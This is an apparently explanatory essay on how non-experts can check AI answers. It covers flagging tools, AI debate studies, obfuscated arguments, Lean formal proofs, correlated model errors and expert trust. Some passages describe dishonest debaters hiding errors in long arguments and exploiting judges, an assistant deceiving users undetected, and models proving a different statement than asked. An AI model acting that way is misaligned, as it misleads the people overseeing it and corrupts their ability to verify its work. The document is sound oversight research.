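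In a test on 13 long chains of reasoning, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the faulty sentences on average, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were faulty. GPT-5 with a simple instruction caught 66%, and 43% of its marks were correct. Chen and colleagues deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss fewer errors. They argue that a user can dismiss a wrong mark more easily than she can search a whole chain. But a user who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell which marks to dismiss, and roughly seven in ten are wrong.

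Sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. Other studies have found that people's opinion of an aid is a poor guide to how well they do with it, so these ratings don't show that ReasonDiag improved accuracy. Two cases suggest how it might help a non-expert. A mathematics student followed the marked lines back from a wrong answer to a subtraction in which the model had failed to borrow a digit. Another participant, who lacked the background for a baseball question, noticed something that takes no knowledge of baseball to see: a statistic described as uncertain early in the model's reasoning was later treated as established.

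### Debate over a text the judge cannot see

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable models debate a question in front of a less capable judge. In a typical experiment, the researchers give each model one of two possible answers to defend. The models make a few short speeches and can reply to each other, then the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer. The proposal rests on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, the model with the true answer will tend to win, even if the judge could not have found that answer alone.

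In most early tests, the judge lacked information but not the ability to understand it. The question was about a story that only the debaters had read. They could quote from it, and software verified the quotations. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges did better with a debate between skilled people than with a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between AI models could also help, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

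Judges in these experiments can immediately understand the quotations debaters give them, but someone with no medical training may gain little from a genuine quotation about how two drugs interact.

### Debate when the judge lacks the skill

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models as judges and compared debates where the judge lacked a text the debaters had with debates where it lacked their skill or knowledge. When the judge lacked the text, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than guessing alone, but letting the judge read the text worked better still. When the judge lacked skill or knowledge, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the results were mixed. One judge did somewhat better with a debate than alone, another showed no clear difference, and the weakest did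 worse.

In those experiments, the researchers told the models which answer to defend. A user normally deals with a model that has picked its own answer, so Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the assigned answer was the one the model would have chosen. With a single adviser, judges usually accepted its answer, whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued against it, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same as with a single adviser, or lower.

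Kenton and colleagues did not train the models to debate. They argue that a proper test of the proposal would involve rewarding debaters for winning and checking whether judges become more accurate over time. This training could also teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Debates with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims about it more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. Talking to an adviser that argued against their existing beliefs lowered their accuracy from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

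*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of which gave three speeches of up to 100 words. The judges had no expertise in the subject, and the debaters had no hidden text to give them an advantage. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject.

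Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% (53 of 92 judges) after it, a change that chance would not easily explain. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8% (39 of 80). However, coin tosses would get at least 53 of 92 right about 9% of the time, and the gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. The debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but it did not make the judges reliable.

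The errors may also have been easier to refute than most. The debater with the false answer had to stay consistent with a broader false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, which the other debater could attack directly. By contrast, an AI's wrong answer to a tax question may contain only one false statement among many true ones, and the opponent would have to find that statement before refuting it.

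Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not help, as accuracy was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Confidence was informative here. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total, so someone who relied on them would need another way to settle most cases.

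Debate had less consistent effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues therefore doubt that weaker models can stand in for people as judges.

### Splitting a long argument

A judge can't follow a long derivation in a few short speeches, so many proposals have the models break the argument into small parts that a person can judge one at a time. In a debate, the person would judge only the part the debaters disagree about.

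Suppose one debater claims that 8,051 is a prime number. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor below 90, so he divides his claim into three parts: there is no such factor from 2 to 29, none from 30 to 59 and none from 60 to 89. His opponent finds that 83 × 97 = 8,051 and points to the third part. The judge needs only one multiplication to see that she is right.

Now suppose the number has 600 digits. Mathematicians have quick tests that can prove a number has factors without finding any, so the opponent may know that the claim is false. But if she has no practical way to find a factor, she can't say which part is wrong. A judge who doesn't understand the test sees an orderly argument in which nobody can name a faulty step.

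Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either, and only needs an argument with so many parts that nobody can find it. The judge can't solve the problem by believing anyone who says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proposed two replies. One is a 2023 version of debate for questions that an honest debater could settle with a calculation of manageable length. The honest debater can compare her calculation with her opponent's and find where they differ. This doesn't help with the 600-digit number, because checking every possible factor would take far too long.

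In their 2025 version, one model divides the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The second model no longer has to identify the faulty part. It can instead assign a probability to each range that might contain the factor. The first model can't show that these estimates are wrong, because it can't locate the factor either. But the guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. The result is also a theorem about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show that a person could follow such a debate.

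### Parts that still need judgment

Splitting a task also fails when the parts are no easier to judge than the whole. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about using AI agents to research whether future AI systems are safe. Part of assessing safety might be judging how much an experiment on a specially built model reveals about a different model. Experts can disagree about this, and breaking the question into smaller calculations doesn't settle it. The researchers still consider splitting useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say that nobody knows how often this is true of safety research.

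The same difficulty arises in everyday cases. A chatbot's advice to have knee surgery could be split into questions about the scan, the operation's success rate, its risks, and how much the pain matters compared with those risks. The patient can look up some of these and answer the last one better than anyone else. But he can't easily judge whether the published success rate applies to someone his age with his kind of injury.

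When a model splits a task into smaller questions, it can also leave out the one people need to answer, or answer most of them itself. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which smaller questions helped people check facts but failed completely to help them detect deception. The questions were about the topic of the conversation, and none asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In Shi and colleagues' own experiment, people often had little left to judge. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

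Even if people judge every part correctly, someone has to combine those judgments into one about the whole. This is easy for a proof, where the conclusion holds if every step does. It is harder when each part is only probably right, because a single mistake can affect several parts. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model is safe. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, they offer far less assurance than ten independent results would.

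Suppose an AI divides its cost estimate for a bridge into ten items, and a different person checks the calculation for each one. All ten items use the same forecast of steel prices, which has a 10% chance of being far too low. If it is, all ten items will be too low, so the chance of a serious overrun is at least 10%, even if every checker did the arithmetic correctly. An official checking the estimate could miss this risk by expecting errors in separate items to partly cancel out, with some too high and others too low.

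## Checks that do not require following the steps

Critics, debates and smaller questions all leave the non-expert with an argument to judge. Sometimes she can avoid judging it by testing the answer itself or by having a computer check the argument.

### Testing the result

Suppose a model reports that 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. A reader who doesn't know how to find such factors can still multiply them on a computer and confirm that the product is correct. This proves that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but if the question asked for a complete factorisation, the reader would also need to check that both factors are prime.

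Some advanced research can be tested this way. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, along with code that demonstrates the attack. In such a scheme, the owner of a secret key uses it to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code can create new keys for HAWK-256, the smallest version, and try the attack on them. Someone who doesn't understand the mathematics could give the program a new public key, sign a message with the secret key it recovers, and see whether ordinary software accepts the signature.

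The demonstration covers only HAWK-256. Anthropic estimates that the attack cuts the work of breaking this version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, which a computer can easily perform. For the two larger versions, the estimates fall from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Nobody can run an attack of that size, so anyone who doubts those figures has to examine the mathematics.

A program is easier to test if an older one already does the same job. Suppose a company has an AI rewrite its payroll software in a newer programming language. The payroll manager can run both versions on the same records and compare the payslips, without knowing what any payslip should contain. If she had no old version, she would need cases with known answers, such as payslips an accountant had confirmed, and she would have far fewer of those than she has records.

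She also needs to worry less about choosing a test that will reveal an error, because the computer can try thousands of records at random. Many of the programmers who checked AI-written code failed to choose such a test. If the new program is wrong for one record in 1,000, the chance that 3,000 random records all match is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, about 5%. But if it is wrong for one in a million, perhaps only for employees who change their tax status in the last week of the year, the same test will miss the error more than 99% of the time. The comparison also can't reveal mistakes the new program copied from the old one.

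Many claims cover infinitely many cases, so no number of tests can prove them. One such claim is that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Anyone can confirm that 11 = 3 + 3 + 5, and a computer can confirm millions of other cases, but the next number might be an exception. Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the claim in 2013. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. In November 2026, a computer confirmed a formal version of it.

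### How a formal proof works

A formal proof is written in a language that a computer program can check. The best-known such language is Lean. A person or a model first writes, in Lean, the definitions and the statement to be proved. The model then writes the proof. Lean breaks the proof into very small inferences, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules of logic. If any inference breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof.

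The kernel's result doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or whether a person could read it. A confident tone and a pleasing layout make human readers less watchful, but they have no effect on the kernel. Anyone with the files can rerun the check, even if they know no mathematics.

The kernel can also have bugs. Lean (2026) includes a July fix for a bug that could have allowed a false theorem in a malicious file to be accepted as proved. Running a second checker written by other people makes such a bug more likely to be noticed.

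The person relying on the proof also has to check that nobody has added an unwanted assumption. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", or declare a new axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Both are easy to find, because Lean flags gaps and can list every axiom a theorem depends on. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this check for one release, whose main files contained no gaps and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A non-expert could do the same check by comparing the axioms Lean lists with the three standard ones.

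An assumption inside the statement is harder to find. Suppose a theorem begins "for every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3". There are no such numbers, so whatever follows is true, and the list of axioms will look normal. In a real theorem, the conflict might be between two technical conditions that only a specialist would recognise as incompatible.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

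Even without such an assumption, a formal statement can fail to say what the user meant. Suppose a school asks how many 40-seat buses it needs for 90 people. A model answers that it needs two, and supplies this proof in Lean:

```
def busesNeeded (people seats : Nat) : Nat := people / seats

theorem trip : busesNeeded 90 40 = 2 := rfl
```

The first line defines the number of buses needed as the number of people divided by the number of seats, where "Nat" means a whole number that is zero or more. The second line states that the result for 90 people and 40 seats is 2. The proof is "rfl", which makes Lean calculate both sides and confirm they are the same.

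Lean accepts this proof because its whole-number division discards the remainder, so 90 / 40 is 2. The proof has no gaps and no added axioms, but two buses would leave ten people without a seat. The name "busesNeeded" has no effect on the check.

The school meant the result to be rounded up. The definition (people + seats − 1) / seats does this, giving 129 / 40, or 3 after Lean discards the remainder. With that definition, Lean would reject the proof that the answer is 2.

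A reader who doesn't know Lean could still find the mistake by checking what the definition gives in an easy case. For 10 people it gives 0 buses, and everybody knows that ten people need a bus. But for a definition in research mathematics, it may take a specialist to know what the easy cases should give.

Software can catch a related problem, in which a model proves something other than the statement it was given. Axiom Math's *verify proof* describes a tool that compares a proof with a statement supplied separately. In its example, the user asks for a proof that 2 = 2 and receives a valid proof that 1 = 1, which the tool rejects. But the tool can't detect an error in the supplied statement. If the school had approved the faulty definition of "busesNeeded", the proof would have passed.

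Lean's manual likewise states that a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning. As noze points out, a mismatch produces no error message, and the resulting theorem is "true and off target".

### How often translations go wrong, and who can tell

The evidence from 2026 comes from individual projects and doesn't give an overall error rate. In May, Meta released what it described as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine calls these versions "riddled with errors". Later projects did much better. In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a group of AI agents had written in 11 days, and experts concluded that it was sound. Independent experts were also satisfied with several large translations by the company Axiom Math. While producing one of them, the company found 96 minor errors in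 47 published papers written by humans.

Checking a translation into Lean can take longer than producing it. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had translated 300 of the main results into Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. Signal Desk attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but it would not detect a wrong sign in the statement if the altered statement was provable.

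How much a person must know to confirm a statement depends mainly on its definitions. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 13 million lines long, but the theorem is only that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. After a short lesson in notation, someone with school algebra could compare the formal statement with that sentence without reading the proof. One of OpenAI's October results, about the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis, has a 199-page proof, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematical library. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for a misleading translation. The nine-line statement is much easier to confirm than the 218 new definitions that came with August's ten results.

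A non-expert may be unable to judge those definitions, but she can count them and ask whether anyone independent has approved them. She should also ask whether the formal theorem covers everything in the accompanying paper, because it often covers less. In October, OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the paper with the Lean version. Both give an algorithm fast enough to refute the hypothesis, but the paper's algorithm has a better guaranteed speed, which Lean did not check.

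The gap was wider in December, when OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Mathematicians already knew that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere can be matched continuously with the standard sphere. The conjecture was that it can also be matched smoothly, without anything like a sudden corner. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the Lean proof establishes that at least one exception exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many exceptions, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

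The Lean proof also uses a different argument from the main paper's. If Lean accepts the proof, a reader can trust the theorem, but she can't assume that anyone has checked the paper's argument.

### What a correct theorem means

A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true long before anyone can say what follows from it. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company obtained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026 and had a Lean version by the next day. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is roughly that waves can stay extremely sharply focused only for a short time. It implies other major conjectures in the same field.

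In one day, a result that only a few specialists could have judged became one that anybody could check by running a program. A non-expert still depends on specialists to confirm that the Lean statement matches the 1991 conjecture, because the conjecture's definitions are much harder to read than Fermat's equation. The check also doesn't explain why the conjecture is true or which other problems the method might solve. OpenAI described the manuscripts in this release as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to interpret them.

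Experts also accept proofs before they understand them. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen published a theorem that left open a stronger version, which an OpenAI model later proved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because there was reportedly a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. A non-expert could have believed the result for the same reason. Yuen's expertise also let him see that the proof started from his own paper and went beyond the limits of his method.

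The difference between truth and importance had more practical consequences in cryptography. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, with machine-checked proofs. Lattice cryptography relies on problems about grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. Two American security standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on it. The main result was a new quantum algorithm for some lattice problems, so people who used the standards wanted to know whether their data was still safe.

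A non-expert could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from the theorem. For problems made of a fixed number of blocks of size n, the algorithm's running time grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n. The standards use blocks of size 256. The base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8, so a reader who ignored the multiple would calculate a running time of 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴. That equals the estimated work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK before Anthropic's attack, and would be alarmingly little for a major standard.

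The attack would actually take vastly more computation than the calculation above suggests. Anthropic had shared its findings two weeks earlier with several members of a panel of cryptographers, who published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards this way, and that earlier attacks, though also impractical, need much less computation. The calculation above leaves out a multiple that depends on the number of blocks and makes an enormous difference. The theorem describes what happens as the blocks get bigger, but the standards gain security by adding more blocks of the same size.

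The panel recommended that organisations continue to adopt the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advised them to choose the highest security level each application could support, and expected the attack to improve. None of this advice follows from the theorem alone, since the panel also had to know how the standards work, what the alternatives are and how such attacks have tended to develop. It also used AI models to help estimate the resources the attack would need, so its reassurance rests partly on calculations that were not formally proved.

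Other experts broadly agreed. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concluded that the algorithms do not break lattice cryptography. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can make the running time grow more slowly with the number of blocks. Tsai also quotes a Reuters report that the result had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in the two standards. This is compatible with the panel's view, since a system can be safe today but look less likely to stay safe for decades.

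### Partial checks in medicine, law and policy

Most advice has no formal statement to prove. To write "this treatment is best for this patient" in Lean, someone would first have to define "best" in terms of the patient's illness, the alternatives and how he weighs pain against risk. A lawyer could formalise a 30-day deadline, but would struggle with a duty to act "reasonably". Outcome tests are also weak, because a patient who recovers might have recovered without the treatment, and an official can't run the same year twice, with and without a new policy.

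A non-expert can still look up each cited source and check whether it exists, whether it says what the AI reports, and whether it is current. Often he can also tell which people it is about. If a chatbot recommends a drug to a 78-year-old man based on a trial that enrolled only people under 65, he can find the age limit in the trial's summary without understanding its statistics. He may not know whether the age difference matters for this drug, but he now has a precise question for his doctor. Reading the cited sources won't reveal a better study that the chatbot left out.

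A non-expert can also redo the calculations. If a policy paper says that a £40 million scheme will give 200,000 households £2,000 each, dividing the total by the number of households gives only £200 each. Dates can be checked too. Thirty days after 12 March is 11 April, so a tenant can reject a reply that gives her until 21 April. But she needs the lease or the law to know whether the period starts when the landlord sends the notice or when she receives it.

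A user can check whether the answer contradicts documents they already have. A patient can compare a treatment plan with his list of allergies, and a tenant can compare advice about her deposit with her lease. The user can also ask the question again in a new conversation and change something that should not matter. The man who told a chatbot that his chest pain was probably heartburn could describe the same symptoms without offering his own guess. If the chatbot now mentions heart disease first, he learns that its earlier answer depended on his suggestion, and he has good reason to see a doctor quickly. If it says heartburn again, both replies could still contain the same mistake.

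## How much weight a weak check deserves

A patient who has looked up the sources and asked the question twice may still feel that an AI's answer is wrong without being able to show why. How seriously he should take that feeling depends on how well he can tell right answers from wrong ones and on how often the AI is wrong.

### The same reader with two AI systems

In the entrance-exam study, people who saw the model's raw reasoning accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, so they rejected 25% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones. Suppose a reader with these rates judges 10,000 answers from each of two AI systems, one that is wrong half the time and one that is wrong 5% of the time.

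| | AI wrong 50% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 3,750 | 7,125 |
| Right answers rejected | 1,250 | 2,375 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2,700 | 270 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 2,300 | 230 |
| Share of rejected answers that are wrong | 65% | 9% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 42% | 3.7% |

About two in three of her objections to the first system's answers are justified, but more than nine in ten of her objections to the second system's answers are mistaken, even though she is equally good at judging both. Her approval also adds little evidence that the second system's answers are right, since 3.7% of those she accepts are wrong, compared with 5% of all its answers.

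Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains the difference. Her objection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.46/0.25, or 1.84. For the first system, the odds rise from 1:1 to 1.84:1, which is a 65% chance that the answer is wrong. For the second, they rise from 1:19 to 1.84:19, which is a 9% chance. After an objection, an answer is more likely wrong than right only if the AI is wrong more than about 35% of the time.

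For the second system, the multiplier would have to exceed 19. The reader could reach that by catching 95% of wrong answers and rejecting only 5% of right ones, or by still catching just 46% of wrong answers but rejecting no more than 2.4% of right ones. When an AI is usually right, a checker becomes much more credible by raising fewer false alarms.

The 9% is an illustration, not a forecast, because the two acceptance rates come from a small study in which half the answers were wrong. A reader who knew that a system was nearly always right would probably object less often, and a better system's errors might be harder to notice.

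The multiplier is also an average over very different objections. If a reader checks a line in a budget with a calculator and gets a different result, she can be almost certain the line is wrong, however reliable the AI usually is. If she only feels that the answer was too simple, the multiplier may be close to 1.

### Overruling an answer or referring it

A reader who objects can overrule the AI or send the answer to an expert. Suppose each answer is a decision on whether an insurance claim is valid, so that overruling means reversing it. With the system that is wrong 5% of the time, she would correct 230 errors but reverse 2,375 correct decisions, raising the number of errors from 500 to 2,645. With the system that is wrong half the time, she would reduce the number of errors from 5,000 to 3,950. Most questions have more than two possible answers, so overruling the AI would also require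 her to find the right one.

Referral does much less damage, because an expert can dismiss a mistaken objection. With the better system, she would refer 2,605 answers. An expert who always judged correctly would find 230 errors among them, or one for every 11 answers reviewed, compared with one in every 20 if he reviewed answers at random. So although most of her objections are mistaken, they nearly double the number of errors the expert finds in the same time. Real experts would find fewer errors, particularly on questions as hard as the medical ones in *FindTheFlaws*.

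Whether 11 reviews are worth one error depends on what the error would cost. Suppose a review costs £50. Reviewing a rejected answer is worthwhile on average if a missed error costs more than about £570, because 9% of such answers are wrong. Reviewing an accepted answer is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than about £1,370, because 3.7% of those are wrong. This leads to three policies:

- If a missed error costs less than £570, the expert need not review anything.
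- If it costs between £570 and £1,370, he should review the answers she rejects.
- If it costs more than £1,370, he should review all of them.

The reader's judgment affects the decision only when the harm from an error would be in the middle range. The harm from a wrong dose of a dangerous drug is far above that range, so a pharmacist should see the answer even if the patient finds the reasoning convincing. These calculations leave out delays and the reader's time, which can also matter, but they show why an organisation might reasonably accept ten needless referrals for each useful one.

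### Judging the source instead of the argument

Philosophers asked how a layperson should treat an expert long before people asked the same question about AI. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having any evidence for it, if she has good reason to think an expert has the evidence. A person who insisted on working everything out herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

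Hardwig's argument favours referring an objection to another expert over using it to overrule the first. He accepts that a layperson may think of a devastating objection, but says only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is devastating. He makes an exception for objections that the expert may be lying, biased or protecting colleagues. These matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument directly.

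In Hardwig's account, an expert deserves deference because he has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. A reader can't assume that an AI has done the same, since the steps it shows may leave out what led to the answer. She needs some other reason to think the AI is reliable on her question.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers what reasons a novice could have to trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

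Arguments give a novice limited help in judging experts. Most of what an expert says in support of a claim is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether it is true. She can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman considers this a reasonable sign of greater expertise. He is more doubtful about quick and smooth replies, because people can learn to give them without knowing the subject. Quick and smooth replies are useless as a sign of expertise in language models, which can reply that way to almost anything.

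### When a second opinion adds something

Goldman also uses Bayes' rule to work out what a second opinion is worth. When expert X states a claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by

P(X believes it, if it is true) / P(X believes it, if it is false).

If expert Y then agrees, they are multiplied again by

P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false).

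A guru's blind follower agrees with him whether he is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1 and the follower's opinion adds nothing. The same holds for anyone who is as likely to share X's mistakes as X's correct beliefs. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a leader whose followers chose him carefully, because the number of followers is then some evidence of his reliability. Even so, a novice needs to know how the opinions are connected before she counts them.

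Suppose two AI models each accept 10% of false claims, and the second accepts 95% of the true claims that the first accepts. If their errors were unrelated, the second model's agreement would multiply the odds that a claim is true by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. When both models accept a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

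When p is 0.10 and ρ is 0.26, both models accept 3.3% of false claims. The second model then accepts about a third of the false claims that the first accepts, and its agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 2.8.

The 0.26 was measured in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested pairs of open-weight models on true and false claims, partly by reading their verdicts from their internal activity instead of their text. With one way of reading them, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But choosing a different family hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another way of reading the verdicts, the share was slightly higher across families. Each model's accuracy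 also mattered, and it varied a great deal from pair to pair. In the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

Polling more models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a reader who didn't know the law couldn't have told which one.

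Better models may even share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. The rate was higher for more accurate models, including those from different companies. Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that the answer key wrongly marks as errors, and accurate models would agree on those.

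The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If all the forecasts have errors of similar size, averaging three helps about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts when the correlation is 0.77, and 2.1 when it is 0.2.

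Asking one model repeatedly can be even less informative. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed coursework in which students put each question to a model 50 times. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a GPQA Diamond question at least 40 times, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the questions, so near-unanimity made an answer only slightly more likely to be right. Repetition was more informative with a smaller model and on competition mathematics, where two wrong answers are less likely to match by chance. GPT-4.1 is now old, and the best current models answer nearly all GPQA Diamond questions correctly, but a model can still repeat the same wrong answer.

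Disagreement between two models is more useful to a non-expert than agreement. In the example with a correlation of 0.26, the second model rejects two thirds of the false claims that the first accepts. The non-expert may not know which model is right, but she has a good reason to ask an expert. Models also share fewer errors with people than with each other, so a human objection can add information even after two models have agreed.

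A non-expert can also test a model by asking it about opposite claims in separate conversations. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a model judges the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, the claim that 61 is larger. If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one, and the non-expert can see that without knowing any arithmetic. The test misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Models that seldom contradict themselves make most of their errors this way, so passing the test is weak evidence that an answer is right.

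### Track records and interests

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Someone whose predictions of this kind keep coming true must have some expertise, even if novices never learn how she makes them. The same applies to a mechanic whose repairs work. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can also place some trust in the people those experts train or recommend.

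An AI can earn a record in the same way if its user eventually learns the right answers, but she needs a lot of them. An AI that is wrong one time in ten has about a 4% chance of getting 30 answers in a row right, and one that is wrong one time in 50 has a 55% chance. Thirty successes in a row are therefore fair evidence against an error rate of one in ten, but almost none against a rate of one in 50. She may also count wrong answers as successes if nothing reveals the errors, as can happen with a tax return that nobody audits.

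A check's record may not apply to a new kind of question. In one of Ding's comparisons, the answer GPT-4.1 gave most often was right on 48% of graduate-level science questions and 17% of competition mathematics problems. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out claims that two models had wrongly accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the datasets it had trained on and about 0.65 on new ones.

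Even the way someone asks a question may matter. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) removed the answer options from GPQA Diamond, and every model he tested then failed the same 12.7% of questions, a larger share than with the options. The increase is weak evidence that the models' knowledge failed to carry over to the new format, because when many models choose among four options, at least one will often guess correctly.

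Human experts have uneven records too, but people have a rough idea of where a cardiologist's competence ends. That is harder to tell with a model that writes equally fluently about heart disease and inheritance tax. A model's record also applies to only one version of it. The students in Ding's study did not note which version they had used, and a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name.

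Interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. A policyholder should likewise be wary if her insurer's chatbot tells her her claim isn't covered. She can get a second opinion from a model run by a company with no stake in the claim.

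Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to notice. Models that different companies trained on human approval could share such a bias, since each may favour answers people like to hear. Comparing the models would not reveal it. AI judges aren't neutral either. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

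### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on human checkers for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A general chatbot that someone asks about her own taxes would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 deals with how companies design these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

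- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

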